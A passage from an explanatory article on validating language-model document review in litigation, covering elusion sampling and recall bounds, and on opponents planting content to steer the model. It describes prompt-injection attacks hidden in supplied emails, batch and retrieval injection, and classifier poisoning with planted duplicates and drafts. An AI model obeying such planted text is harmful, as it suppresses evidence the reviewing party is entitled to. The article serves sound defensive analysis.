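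The single best estimate of recall can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, the review has found 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000 among 100,000 discards, so true recall is 25%. With samples of 100 from each pool, the average estimate is 31%, because samples with too few relevant discards raise the estimate much more than samples with too many lower it.

Webber recommends a Bayesian method. It starts from a weak assumption about how many relevant documents each pool holds, updates that assumption with the sample, and simulates plausible recall values. In his tests the intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time on average. That average is taken over many hypothetical collections, whereas an exact bound holds for each collection separately. Exact bounds are usually more cautious than they need to be, so they give wider intervals. The extra width seems worth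 accepting when an opponent supplied the documents, since the opponent's collection may not resemble the simulated ones.

The poll formula is also the source of e-discovery's popular sample size of about 2,400 documents, which gives a margin of error of ±2% at 95% confidence. Yang and colleagues report that early elusion testing led practitioners to fixate on the number 2,399. Grossman and Cormack object that practitioners misunderstand the 2%, which is a percentage of all the documents sampled from, not of the relevant ones. In the running example, that is 9,000 documents in either direction, which is too wide to be useful for judging a review that found 40,000. A sample of 2,399 with no relevant documents supports a much tighter upper bound of about 562 missed documents, but the margin of error does not show this.

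Estimating recall to within a few percentage points in both directions can require people to label a very large number of documents. Yang and colleagues calculate that a margin of five percentage points requires about 385 relevant documents in a random sample of the whole collection. If 1% of the collection is relevant, people would have to label about 38,500 documents to find that many. In the running example, labeling 1,500 is enough because the lawyers already know how many relevant documents the review found, very few relevant documents are missing, and the team needs only a lower limit on recall.

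### Checking until the review passes

The 5% error rate applies to a single test, but teams often run several. If the sample contains relevant documents, they add those documents to the training data or revise the prompt, run the review again, and draw a new sample. They stop when a sample contains no relevant documents.

If a team keeps revising its review and drawing new samples until one contains no relevant documents, the final result is too optimistic, as Lewis, Yang and Frieder explain in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021). Each new sample is another chance to pass by luck. A pile with 898 relevant documents has about a 5% chance of producing a clean sample of 1,500. If the team tried five times and its revisions made no difference, the chance of at least one clean sample would be about 23%.

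A milder form of the bias appears even when the team uses the same sample throughout. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a large collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is 50% recall. The team first labels a random sample of ten documents, then reviews the collection until it has reached five of them. Estimated recall is then exactly 50%, but true recall averages about 45%.

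One remedy is to plan the number of tests and divide the error allowance among them. With five planned tests at 1% each, a clean sample of 1,500 limits M to 1,379 instead of 898. Every test needs a fresh sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that once a team has used labels to improve a review, it cannot use the same labels to certify the improved version, and even knowing whether the last test passed or failed counts as using them. This applies to language models because teams routinely revise a prompt after seeing its mistakes.

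Lewis and colleagues offer a different fix for reviews in which people read the documents in order, usually from the highest-ranked down. Before the review starts, the team labels a random sample of the whole collection for relevance and decides how many of the relevant documents in it reviewers must reach before they stop. If the sample contains 14 relevant documents and the goal is 80% recall with 95% confidence, the review continues until reviewers have reached all 14.

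The team uses 14 documents because that keeps the chance of stopping before 80% recall below 5%. When the reviewers reach 80% recall, each of the 14 has about an 80% chance of having already turned up, so the chance that all of them have is 0.8^14, or 4.4%. With 13 documents, it would be 5.5%. Progress checks cannot bias the result, because the team has already fixed the stopping point and never compares a changing estimate with a target.

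This is called a quantile rule because it locates the point in the review order by which a given fraction of the relevant documents have appeared. With larger samples, the team can stop before finding every relevant document in the sample. With 30 relevant sample documents it stops at the 28th, with 158 at the 135th, and with 457 at the 380th. In general, with r relevant sample documents, it stops at the jth, where j is the smallest number for which a binomial count with r trials and an 80% success rate falls below j at least 95% of the time.

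Using only 14 sample documents often makes the whole review more expensive, because the last of the 14 may be a very odd document that the ranking puts near the bottom, and the reviewers have to keep reading until they reach it. In one of Lewis and colleagues' test categories, the most expensive of 100 simulated reviews cost 14 times as much with 14 sample documents as with 30. If the stopping rule requires finding every sample document, one labelling mistake could also keep the review going almost indefinitely.

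A language model that labels the whole collection in one pass has no review order, so the quantile rule does not apply to it directly. A team could use the rule if the model scored each document and people read them from the highest score down.

### A court protocol in full

Grossman and Cormack publish a validation protocol that lawyers can copy. They adapted it from a 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Grossman served in that case as special master, an expert whom the court appoints to manage part of a dispute.

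Under the model protocol, validation begins when the party handing over documents reasonably believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents it has no right to withhold. The party divides the whole collection into strata, or groups that it samples separately. The table applies these strata to the running example, assuming that lawyers read all 50,000 documents the model marked relevant and rejected 10,000 of them.

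| Stratum | Documents in the running example | Sample size | Documents that each sampled one represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as relevant by the review | 40,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Rejected by human reviewers | 10,000 | 400 | 25 |
| Excluded by the software and unread | 450,000 | 1,600 | 281 |
| Excluded by a keyword search beforehand | None | 1,600 if the party used keywords | None |

The party combines the samples and shuffles them. A lawyer who knows the case then labels every document without seeing which stratum it came from, how anyone labelled it before, or what score the software gave it. The samples therefore test the human reviewers as well as the software. This is one of the protocol's strengths, because a relevant document is lost whether the software discards it or a tired reviewer rejects it.

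To estimate recall, the party multiplies the number of relevant documents in each sample by the number of documents each sampled document represents. It then divides the first stratum's total by the total for all strata. Suppose the expert agreed with all the lawyers' decisions in the first two samples but found four relevant documents among the 1,600 unread ones. Those four would represent 1,125 missed documents, and estimated recall would be 40,000 / 41,125, or 97.3%. The protocol requires only this single estimate. If the 40,000 is treated as known, the exact 95% floor would be 94.0%.

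The two smaller samples estimate the share of relevant documents in their strata to within five percentage points. Grossman and Cormack chose 1,600 for the unread documents because finding no relevant documents in a sample of that size puts elusion at no more than 0.23%. The running example has a lower bound of 0.2% despite its smaller sample because the 0.23% figure matches a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. The one-sided bound for 1,600 is 0.19%.

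After the labelling, the party gives its opponent a table of the expert's decisions, the recall estimate, and copies of any relevant documents from the samples it had not already handed over, except privileged ones. The two sides then discuss whether the review is complete. A recall estimate of around 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but does not prove one, so the parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important. The target is this low partly because competent reviewers often disagree about relevance, which lowers the measured recall of even good work.

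If too many important documents are still missing, the review continues and the party may have to repeat the validation. The protocol does not adjust the confidence level for repeated tests, so a party that passes on its third attempt has weaker evidence than one that passes on its first. This does limited harm in ordinary litigation because the parties negotiate over the actual documents and the recall figure is only part of the evidence.

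The original *Broiler Chicken* order used larger samples. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, the party sampled 500 relevant documents, 500 that people had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded, and these requirements applied even to a review done entirely by people. In its *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), a federal court adopted similar procedures for a case brought by peanut farmers.

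*Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) collects more than twenty protocols and related court filings, and their requirements vary a good deal. A case about 3M's military earplugs used a sample of 1,750 documents to measure elusion. Another, about contaminated blood-pressure drugs, required 5,000 documents from at least six strata.

The dispute in *Epic v. Apple* shows how a supplying party could inflate recall. Of the about 3.8 million documents Apple had handed over, 2.2 million were versions of one automatic email about changes to iTunes content. Epic argued that these emails were worthless but easy to find, so Apple could report recall above 75% even if it had found only 57% of everything else. The final order excluded from the validation any document that made up more than 2% of the collection.

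An opponent can also inflate recall by adding bulk mail to the documents it supplies. If 30,000 of the 40,000 relevant documents in the running example were copies of one trivial notice, the clean sample would still give a lower bound on recall of 97.8%, but the lower bound for the other 10,000 would be 91.8%. The upper bound of 898 missed documents would be the same either way, so it is the safer figure to rely on when the opponent controls what goes into the collection.

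## What should count as a steered decision?

An elusion test counts misses regardless of their cause, so it can limit the damage from planted content without detecting that content. A party that wants to know whether its opponent manipulated the review needs a definition that separates steering from ordinary error.

The natural definition compares two versions of the same document. Let xᵢ be document i as the opponent supplied it, and let cᵢ be the same document without the planted content. Let f be the whole review procedure, including the model, the lawyer's prompt and the text extraction. The decision on document i is steered if f(xᵢ) ≠ f(cᵢ), and for a collection of N documents:

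steering rate = (number of documents with f(xᵢ) ≠ f(cᵢ)) / N

A document with no planted content adds nothing to the count, because its two versions are identical. (This assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same text, which often turns out to be false.)

The definition covers both false statements and instructions, which is useful because the two can be hard to tell apart. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a person would read "this file has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, while a model might treat it as an order. We don't need to classify the sentence to ask whether the decision would have been different without it.

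### Why the clean version is often missing

If the opponent added white text to a genuine email from 2019, the clean version is the email without the white text. But if the opponent wrote a memo from scratch and gave it a false date, the clean version might be the memo with the true date, the memo with no date, or no memo at all, and the model could decide differently in each case. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, trace this problem to causal inference, where a change has no single effect if there are several ways to make it and they have different effects. Their examples include swapping a patient's gender in a medical question, which, unlike the invented memo, has an original version.

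Removing text also cannot distinguish planted content from evidence. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) protects AI agents by rerunning each step with a version of the outside text that is much less able to instruct the agent, and blocking any action the agent no longer takes. This works because a request to summarise some emails gives an agent no reason to send money, so a payment that depends on the wording of an email is suspicious. But the paper excludes attacks that change only what the model writes, such as a biased paper review, and cases where the user lets the outside text fully determine the action. Document review comes close to both exclusions, because the lawyer wants the document to determine the answer and "not relevant" is a permitted answer.

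*CausalArmor* (2026) describes leave-one-out removal, which measures how much a piece of text influences a model by taking it out and looking at the change. In document review, a large influence does not prove manipulation, because deleting the one damaging paragraph from a genuine email would also change the model's decision, as it should. Somebody therefore first has to find the suspect words and judge that they do not belong.

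The reviewing party can therefore define a steering rate for all 500,000 documents but usually cannot measure it. It can measure steering in experiments where it plants the content itself, and on particular documents where it has found something suspicious.

### What the elusion test still bounds

Let K be the number of relevant documents that planted content moved into the discard pile. Each of them is relevant and sits in the discard pile, so each is also one of the M missed documents. Hence:

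K ≤ M

Any valid upper bound on M is also an upper bound on K, so the team can bound K without clean versions of the documents. In the running example, the clean sample of 1,500 gives an upper bound of 898 on K at 95% confidence.

The bound does not estimate K, which could be anything from zero to 898. If the sample contained three relevant documents, the bound on M would rise to 2,322 and the bound on K would rise with it, even if all three were ordinary mistakes. The team would have to examine those three documents to learn more.

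K also leaves out several kinds of steered decision, some of them harmless:

| Document | Where planted content moves it | Effect on the reviewing party | What limits the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Discard pile | Loses evidence | Elusion test |
| Not relevant | Marked set | Wastes reading time | Reading or sampling the marked set |
| Relevant | Marked set | Gains a document the model would have missed | No test needed |
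| Not relevant | Discard pile | Avoids a document the model would have wrongly marked | No test needed |

If lawyers read all 50,000 marked documents and reject 10,000, planted content steered at most 10,000 worthless documents into the marked set. If they label only 400 and reject 80, the exact 95% upper bound on that number is about 11,800. Both limits are weak because a model with 80% precision could make 10,000 such errors without an attacker. The elusion test gives a tighter limit because missed documents are much rarer.

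### The paired test and its baselines

Suppose a lawyer notices that 200 discarded emails carry an odd routing note. The team can test whether the note affects the model's decisions by removing it from a copy of each email, running both versions through the same model with the same prompt, and counting how often the decision changes. This is a paired test because each email is compared with its own copy. The count means little by itself because decisions can also change for two other reasons.

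Almost any edit can change a model's answer. In the experiment that opens *Compared to What?*, DeepSeek-R1 answered 919 medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of bias. Applying the same comparison to an earlier study of medical models removed most of its findings, leaving 5 significant results out of 120 tests.

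The team therefore needs a second copy of each email with a harmless edit of about the same length, such as removing an ordinary footer. The effect of the routing note is the share of decisions that change when the team removes the note, minus the share that change when it removes the footer. To see how uncertain that difference is, the team can redraw the 200 emails at random with replacement, perhaps a thousand times, and recalculate the difference each time.

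*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* used a similar control when testing tools that detect injections in contracts. The researchers compared each doctored contract with its original, and also inserted irrelevant boilerplate and a harmless instruction addressed to a machine. Much of one detector's apparent skill was sensitivity to editing, since it flagged 54% of the contracts containing certain attacks but also 38% of those with harmless inserts.

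The other reason is that a model can give different answers to the same text. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) ran GPT-5.4 twice over 1,131 research abstracts under nominally identical conditions. The two runs kept similar shares of the abstracts, between 42% and 45%, but disagreed on 94 of them (8.3%), including 29 studies that people later confirmed were eligible.

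In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 identical requests to 14 commercial deployments, five times a day for two days. Twelve of the deployments changed at least one label. The chance that two runs on the same day would disagree about a label ranged from zero to 13.7% across deployments. One Gemini model gave the same labels all day and then changed one or two of them the next day.

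Repeating a run can change as many of a model's decisions as the effect being tested. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared two ways of asking a model to label contracts. Switching between them changed 4 of 90 labels, and repeating a run also changed 4 of 90. On a task closer to legal analysis, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) found that two runs of one model agreed less about the legal issues in a judgment than two human experts did (78% against 88% on a standard measure of overlap).

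These tasks were probably harder than deciding whether a lunch invitation is relevant to a patent dispute, so we should not expect the same disagreement rates across a whole discard pile. But even a 1% rate would mean disagreement on 5,000 of the 500,000 documents, far more than a careful opponent would need to steer.

### When the model's answers vary

If the model's answers vary between runs, there may be no fact about whether planted content changed one particular decision. The team can still ask how much it changed the probability that the model discards the document. Let p be that probability for the document as supplied, and p₀ the probability for the clean version. The effect is p − p₀.

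Estimating the effect of planted content requires repeated runs of both the supplied version and a clean version. If the model discards the supplied version in 18 of 20 runs and the clean version in 3 of 20, the planted content raised the chance of discard from about 15% to about 90%. A single pair of runs would be much less informative, because the model will reach different decisions in half of all pairs on a borderline document that it discards half the time, even with nothing planted in it.

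The team should rerun the supplied version rather than reuse the original decision, because some documents are discarded by chance and will often come back as relevant on a second run even if nothing is removed from them. The team should also run the supplied and edited versions mixed together on the same day, because some models change between days.

A team that runs its own model can remove this source of variation. Servers process several requests at once, and how they are grouped can slightly change the arithmetic and therefore the answer. Suzuki configured a server so that the grouping made no difference, and all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. With that setting off, the same model changed its label on 5 of 70 prompts. The setting made the run 18% slower. It doesn't make the model less sensitive to harmless edits, so the team would still need the footer comparison.

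The elusion test is just as strong when the model's decisions vary between runs, because assessors sample from the decisions the model actually made. The result applies only to that run, so if the team runs the review again, it needs a new sample from the different discard pile.

### Steered summaries

A model can mark a damaging email as relevant and still describe it as routine. Li and colleagues found that an injection could leave a paper's score roughly unchanged while softening the written criticism. An elusion test will not catch a misleading description if the email was correctly marked relevant. The description does little harm if lawyers read every marked document themselves, but if they use summaries to decide which documents deserve attention, they could miss the email just as they would if the model had discarded it.

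The closest equivalent to an elusion test is to draw a random sample of summaries and have assessors compare each with its document. The team has to decide beforehand what counts as misleading, such as leaving out a fact that a lawyer on the case would want to know. If none of 300 sampled summaries is misleading, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 500 of the 50,000 are. The same limit applies to steered summaries that mislead in this way, by the same reasoning that puts K within M.

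A paired test for summaries is harder because two summaries of one document will rarely match word for word, even when neither was steered. Even the evidence a model quotes is less stable than its label. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of Suzuki's 70 prompts in one day and cited different passages on 23.

*CounterSteer* (2026) tests whether a defence against injection damages ordinary summaries, using a method that review teams could borrow. A second model compares two unlabelled outputs and classifies them as equivalent, degraded or doing a different task. It repeats the comparison three times, with the order shuffled each time, and the majority classification is used. The only source text this judge receives is the clean version, so planted content can't reach it that way. The researchers also inserted deliberately corrupted pairs to check the judge, and discarded three batches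 that failed the check because they had built those pairs incorrectly. A review team would need a similar check, along with pairs of summaries from the same clean document to measure how often the judge finds differences when nothing was planted.

### Three denominators

A steering rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose the opponent plants instructions in 100 documents and steers the model on 10 of them, including five of the eight emails that could decide the case. The steering rate is 10% for the documents with planted instructions and 62.5% for the eight emails.

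| Denominator | Steered decisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 500,000 documents | 10 | 0.002% |
| The 100 documents with planted content | 10 | 10% |
| The eight documents that matter most | 5 | 62.5% |

For the same attack, a software vendor might quote a success rate of 0.002%, a security researcher 10%, and the losing lawyer 62.5%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. Its analogy for an invalid comparison is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

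Benchmarks normally calculate an attack's success rate by dividing by the number of documents with planted content, which the researchers know because they planted it. An elusion test gives an upper limit on suppressed documents as a share of the whole collection, where 898 would be about 0.18%. The reviewing party cannot convert that limit into a success rate because it does not know how many documents contain planted content. The test also cannot limit the share of important documents lost, because all eight important documents could be among the 898.

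### When one document changes decisions about others

The definition so far assumes that the model's decision on a document depends only on that document, which isn't true in several common designs. In those designs, a decision is steered if it would have been different had the opponent planted nothing anywhere in the collection. The decision on an email with no planted content can therefore be steered by content planted in another file.

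**Batched prompts** save money by putting several documents into one request. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (Yue and Yao, 2025) tested batches of five questions, with an instruction added to one of them, such as to subtract 1 from every answer. GPT-4o followed the planted instructions in 92.5% of answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 69.8%. Doubling the batch to ten questions made almost no difference. Telling the model to treat each question independently cut Claude's rate below 2% but did little for small models. These models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but any model that reads several documents in one prompt is still exposed to instructions in all of them when it judges each one.

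**Retrieval** means software searches the collection for passages related to a question and gives them to the model. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues note that one poisoned document can affect every user whose question retrieves it (*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, 2026). An opponent could write a document that matches many likely questions.

If a model keeps a **running summary** of the case as it reads, a false statement in an early document could influence its decisions on thousands of later ones.

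Agents that search a collection on their own combine these problems. In one of Breitinger and colleagues' demonstrations, a disk image held two unaltered photographs of rhinoceroses and a text note claiming they showed a triceratops. When asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model read the note and answered no. This was a single run with a small model that could not view the images, and the attacks succeeded less often against larger models.

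A paired test must rerun everything that could have influenced the decision. Removing suspect text from one email and rerunning only that email would miss an instruction three documents earlier in the same batch. The unit to sample and rerun is therefore the whole batch or, for an agent, the whole session.

The choice of unit also changes the upper bound on steering. Suppose the model reads the 500,000 documents in 25,000 batches of 20. The team picks 75 batches at random, tests all 1,500 documents in them, and finds no steering. If the team treated these as 1,500 independent draws, it would conclude that at most 0.2% of decisions, or about 1,000, were steered. But one planted instruction can steer all 20 decisions in its batch, so the team has made only 75 independent draws. The correct upper bound is 3.9% of batches, which is about 980 batches containing 19,600 documents.

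The elusion test avoids this problem if the team draws documents individually from the final discard pile. Its guarantee comes from the random draw, so it holds even if many of the misses share a cause.

A team that suspects one document is steering the model's decisions on others, but has found no planted text, can compare the model's decision on each document in its batch with its decision on that document alone. This doesn't require a clean version of any document, but it cannot reveal a document that steers only the decision about itself. The team also needs a baseline, because batch size can affect decisions even without an attacker. Figalová and colleagues found that models missed more eligible studies when they received all the abstracts at once than when they received them in smaller files.

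### Poisoning a classifier with duplicates and drafts

A trained classifier is an extreme case, since the documents used for training affect its decisions on all the others. Guha and colleagues work through an example based on a patent dispute between Qualcomm and Broadcom. Qualcomm denied taking part in a standards body called the Joint Video Team (JVT), but the trial revealed that it had failed to hand over 21 emails sent to one of its employees from the JVT mailing list. No classifier was involved in the dispute, but Guha and colleagues ask how someone could have used one to hide those emails.

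One method is to pack the collection with duplicates. An insider finds emails that mention the mailing list but have nothing to do with the dispute, and makes 1,000 backup copies of each. Twenty such emails would produce 20,000 copies in a collection of 500,000. A random training set of 2,000 documents would contain about 80 copies and probably none of the 21 relevant emails. Reviewers would correctly label the copies not relevant, and the classifier would learn that "JVT" is a sign of irrelevance.

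Removing exact duplicates defeats that version of the attack. The insider could respond by writing thousands of slightly different draft emails, each containing the phrase "JVT Mailing List" followed by irrelevant material. Email systems often back up drafts automatically, and in *Oracle v. Google*, Google accidentally gave Oracle eight autosaved drafts of an important email. An employee who expected a lawsuit could plant the drafts before it began, without the company's lawyers knowing.

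Guha and colleagues distinguish this data poisoning from an adversarial example, a document altered so that an already trained classifier misjudges that document alone. Poisoning is harder to trace. The 21 emails contain nothing suspicious, so there is no text to remove for a paired test, and the assessors labeled all the drafts correctly. To measure the effect, the team would have to remove the drafts, retrain the classifier and rerun the whole review, so the unit to count is the entire training run.

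In Guha and colleagues' example, the company hiding the emails also supplies the documents that train the classifier. The same attack could work when the reviewing party trains the classifier on its opponent's documents, because the drafts would be among them. The attack is hypothetical, and it may work less well in TAR 2.0, where people keep correcting the software's highest-ranked suggestions. But their small simulation suggests that a classifier may be easy to mislead. They gave one a JVT email as its starting example and used it to search for a single set of JVT meeting notes among 1,329 irrelevant emails. It confidently misclassified the notes until about the 400th round of labelling.

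### What reading each document alone restores

A language model that needs no training set can avoid most of these problems by reading each document in a separate request. Relativity says its *aiR for Review* works this way, reviewing each document independently without learning from earlier ones. It also says that other documents do not affect the tool's document summaries.

The original definition works again with this design because planted content can steer only the decision on its own document. An opponent who wants to suppress 900 emails therefore has to doctor all 900. The document is again the right unit for a paired test, and a clean result on 1,500 randomly chosen documents counts as 1,500 draws.

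Isolation can also support stronger guarantees when a system combines several sources. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, split retrieved passages into groups, had a model answer from each group separately, and combined the answers in a way that limited any one group's influence. On one set of questions, they could prove that 38% of answers would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of passages. The ordinary method offered no such proof for any answer. This guarantee doesn't transfer to relevance decisions, because there are no other documents to offset an instruction hidden in a damaging email.

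Reviewing each document in isolation also removes context. An email that reads "fine, go ahead" may be damaging only in light of the message it answers, and a model that reads it alone will probably discard it. Teams can instead review each email thread as a unit, so that planted content can affect only the thread it appears in.

Less obviously, planted content in one document can affect decisions about others through the prompt. Lawyers revise the prompt after seeing the model's mistakes on a small set of documents, which the opponent also supplied. If planted content causes some of those mistakes, the lawyers may add a rule to correct them, and the model will then apply that rule to all 500,000 documents.

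## Which statistical guarantees hold when the attacker chooses the documents?

Planted content can influence a model through a document's own text, through another document in the same batch, or through the lawyer's prompt. None of these weakens the elusion test, provided the team draws its sample after the model has finished. The upper bound of about 900 missed documents still holds at 95% confidence even if the opponent chooses every document and knows the model, the prompt and the sample size. However, the opponent must not learn which 1,500 documents the assessors will read until it can no longer change anything.

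### Why the bound survives any choice of documents

By the time of the draw, the discard pile has N = 450,000 documents, of which M are relevant. The opponent may have influenced M, and it may have decided exactly which documents the model would miss. But the computer that draws the sample picks entries from a list without processing their text. If X is the number of relevant documents in a sample of n, then:

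P(X = x) = C(M, x) × C(N − M, n − x) / C(N, n)

This is the same hypergeometric distribution as before, now for any count instead of only zero. The formula depends on M, but not on what the documents contain, why the model discarded them or where they sit in the list.

The proof that the bound works is short. For a count x, the upper bound U(x) is the largest m for which a pile with m relevant documents has at least a 5% chance of giving x or fewer. Low counts become less likely as m rises, so every m above U(x) has less than a 5% chance. Now suppose the bound is wrong, meaning that M is above U(X). Then the sample has produced a count so low that a pile with M relevant documents would produce it, or a lower one, less than 5% of the time. Let x* be the highest count that low. The bound is wrong only when X is x* or less, and by the definition of x* that happens less than 5% of the time. (If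 no count is that low, the bound is never wrong.)

For example, if M is 1,000, the bound is wrong only when the sample is clean, which happens about 3.5% of the time. The argument works for every M from zero to 450,000, so no choice helps the opponent. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the bound holds for each choice it might make. The bound on M also applies to K, the number of relevant documents that planted content moved into the pile.

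Statisticians call this design-based inference, because all the randomness comes from the design of the sample. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, treat the objects in the population as "fixed and nonrandom", so only the order of observation is random. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, model an election audit in which an adversary inspects the ballots, sorts them into batches, labels them and invents the machine's results. All of this is fixed before the auditor starts drawing ballots. By their definition, an audit counts as risk-limiting only if its error rate stays below the limit for every possible adversary.

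### Guarantees that need a stable source of documents

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also use a different model, in which documents are independent draws from an unchanging source. Under that assumption, the team can use a sample to draw conclusions about documents it has not yet received, whereas a design-based bound covers only the set of documents from which the team sampled. But an opponent is not an unchanging source, so the conclusions about future documents may not hold.

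Suppose a vendor tests its tool on 3,000 documents with planted instructions, and the model follows none of them. By the rule of three, the attack's success rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, for documents sampled the same way. But the opponent can try other wordings until one works, then put that one in 900 emails. The attack's success rate in the lawsuit could then be close to 100%, even though the vendor calculated its bound correctly.

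Validation from an earlier case has the same weakness. A clean elusion test in that case is decent evidence that the model works on ordinary business email, but it doesn't limit how high the model's error rate could be on documents chosen by a new opponent.

Conformal methods look more promising because they require no assumption about what the documents are like. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari mention one, Conformal Risk Control, as a general way to limit errors such as missed relevant documents. In a simple conformal method, the model scores 99 documents the team knows to be relevant, and the team sets the cut-off at the fifth-lowest score. A new relevant document then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the cut-off, because it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the documents are ranked by score.

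That reasoning assumes the 100 documents are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. If the 99 came from an earlier case and the new one is an email with a planted instruction, its rank is no longer random, because the opponent has pushed it to the bottom.

The team can make the method valid again by drawing the 99 relevant documents at random from the opponent's collection after it arrives. Those documents are then exchangeable with the relevant ones left behind, including any with planted content. In the running example, about 8% of the collection is relevant, so the team would have to label about 1,240 random documents to find 99 relevant ones. The 5% is an average over possible draws, so any single draw could do worse.

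### Election audits

The most developed use of sampling against an adversary is the risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark devised in 2007 to check election results. Because someone may have hacked the machines that count the ballots, auditors draw paper ballots at random and read them until they have strong evidence for the reported winner or have counted every ballot by hand. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. Lindeman and Stark (2012) stress that the limit applies whatever caused the wrong outcome, including bugs, equipment failures and deliberate fraud.

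In their simplest example, a candidate reportedly won 60% of the vote. The auditors start with the number 1, multiply it by 1.18 for each sampled ballot that supports the winner and by 0.82 for each that supports anyone else, and confirm the result when the number passes 9.9. Fourteen straight votes for the winner would be enough, though 120 ballots is more typical. If the candidate had only half the vote, the number would stay at 1 on average. Because it also never goes negative, it would then have only about a one-in-ten chance of ever passing 9.9, so the risk limit is about 10%.

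Appel and Stark calculate that an audit of about 80 ballots, out of more than seven million, could have confirmed who advanced from California's 2018 primary for governor. So few would have been enough because changing the outcome would have taken more than 300,000 wrong votes. A lawsuit has no such margin, since five suppressed emails might decide it.

Election auditors can also correct a wrong result with a full hand count, a remedy that a document team usually lacks. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) contrasts audits that are likely to find at least one error when the outcome is wrong with audits that are likely to lead to a full hand count. For a document team, the equivalent would be reading all 450,000 discards, so in practice the team has to accept a higher bound or improve the review and test again.

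A risk-limiting audit catches counting errors large enough to change an election's outcome. Verified Voting's *The Role of Risk-Limiting Audits in Evidence-Based Elections* points out that the audit does not reveal whether anyone hacked the machines. Similarly, an elusion test can't reveal planted content.

An election audit's statistical guarantee depends on reliable paper ballots. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines the correct outcome as what a full hand count of the paper ballots would show, and warns that an audit generally can't detect unreliable ones. Appel and Stark worry most about touchscreen devices that print the voter's ballot. In one experiment, researchers had a device misprint one vote on each ballot, and only 7% of voters noticed. At that rate, a hacked device that altered 5% of votes could leave about 4.65% altered without voters noticing. If that changed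 the winner, auditors would confirm the wrong one from the altered ballots. Appel and Stark want officials to check seals, custody logs and ballot counts before they rely on any audit.

In document review, the closest equivalent to the paper ballot is the document as the assessor reads it, and here the opponent supplied it. The elusion test therefore bounds the number of documents that assessors would call relevant if they read the whole pile. M excludes any email whose false date fools both the assessors and the model, and any email that the opponent never handed over.

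### The conditions, and what happens without them

**The sample's guarantee holds only if nobody can change the documents after the draw.** If the opponent learned which 1,500 documents the team had sampled and could replace the others, it could plant anything in the remaining 448,500 without affecting the sample. Parties also replace documents for innocent reasons, such as a bad scan. The team can record a digital fingerprint of every file before the draw to detect replacements, and treat any it finds as new documents that need their own sample.

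**Every document in the pile is on the list exactly once.** Files that the software failed to open may never reach the list. If there are 2,000 of them, the team's upper limit on missed documents rises from 896 to 2,896. Fuller and colleagues describe a subtler failure in elections. If several ballots carry the same identifier, the machine's records can include invented votes under identifiers that appear on no ballot, and auditors who draw physical ballots will never find them. Opponents usually number the documents they supply, so the reviewing party should assign its own numbers and build the list from the files it received. Appel and Stark likewise advise counting ballots without relying on the voting system, because otherwise the system is being used to check itself.

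Some sampled files will be corrupt or locked with a password. Replacing them with other random documents would let the opponent hide evidence in broken files. *MERGE* (2024), a design for voting at remote locations, uses a safer rule for missing ballots, which Bañuelos and Stark proved sound. Auditors treat a sampled ballot they can't find as the one that would most damage the reported result. A document team would likewise count an unreadable file as relevant. Five such files in an otherwise clean sample would raise the upper bound to about 3,150, so the team has good reason to demand working copies before drawing the sample.

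**The opponent cannot predict the sample.** Appel and Stark say that auditors should choose the sample only after election officials have committed to their vote totals, and that several American states roll dice in public to seed the random number generator. A private review needs only a random seed that the opponent doesn't know, so it can skip the public dice roll.

Giving every document an equal chance of selection is not enough. If the team picks a random starting point among the first 300 discards and then takes every 300th document, each document still has a 1-in-300 chance. But an opponent who could predict the order of the list could place 1,500 relevant documents exactly 300 apart. The sample would then miss all of them 299 times out of 300, and the team would report a limit of about 900 relevant documents.

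**The model's decisions must be recorded before the sample is drawn.** If the team reruns the model afterwards, some relevant documents may move into the discard pile without having had a chance of being sampled. The sample also has to be drawn outside the model. If an AI agent runs the whole workflow, planted text might cause it to leave certain documents out of the sample. A short script can draw the sample without reading the documents.

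A bound based on one sample assumes that the team does not redraw after a bad result. The warning from Lewis and colleagues about repeated tests applies here too. A team that keeps drawing until a sample is clean will eventually get one from almost any document set, so a bound based on that sample alone provides no statistical confidence.

**The proof assumes that the labels are correct.** It relies on the number of relevant documents found in the sample, so it fails if the assessors overlook some, whether through ordinary mistakes or because planted content deceived them.

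### When documents arrive in instalments

Large collections often arrive in instalments over several months. Between deliveries, the supplying party may notice which emails the other side asks witnesses about, work out which ones the model probably missed, and plant different content in the next instalment. A clean sample from the first instalment therefore provides no statistical guarantee about later ones.

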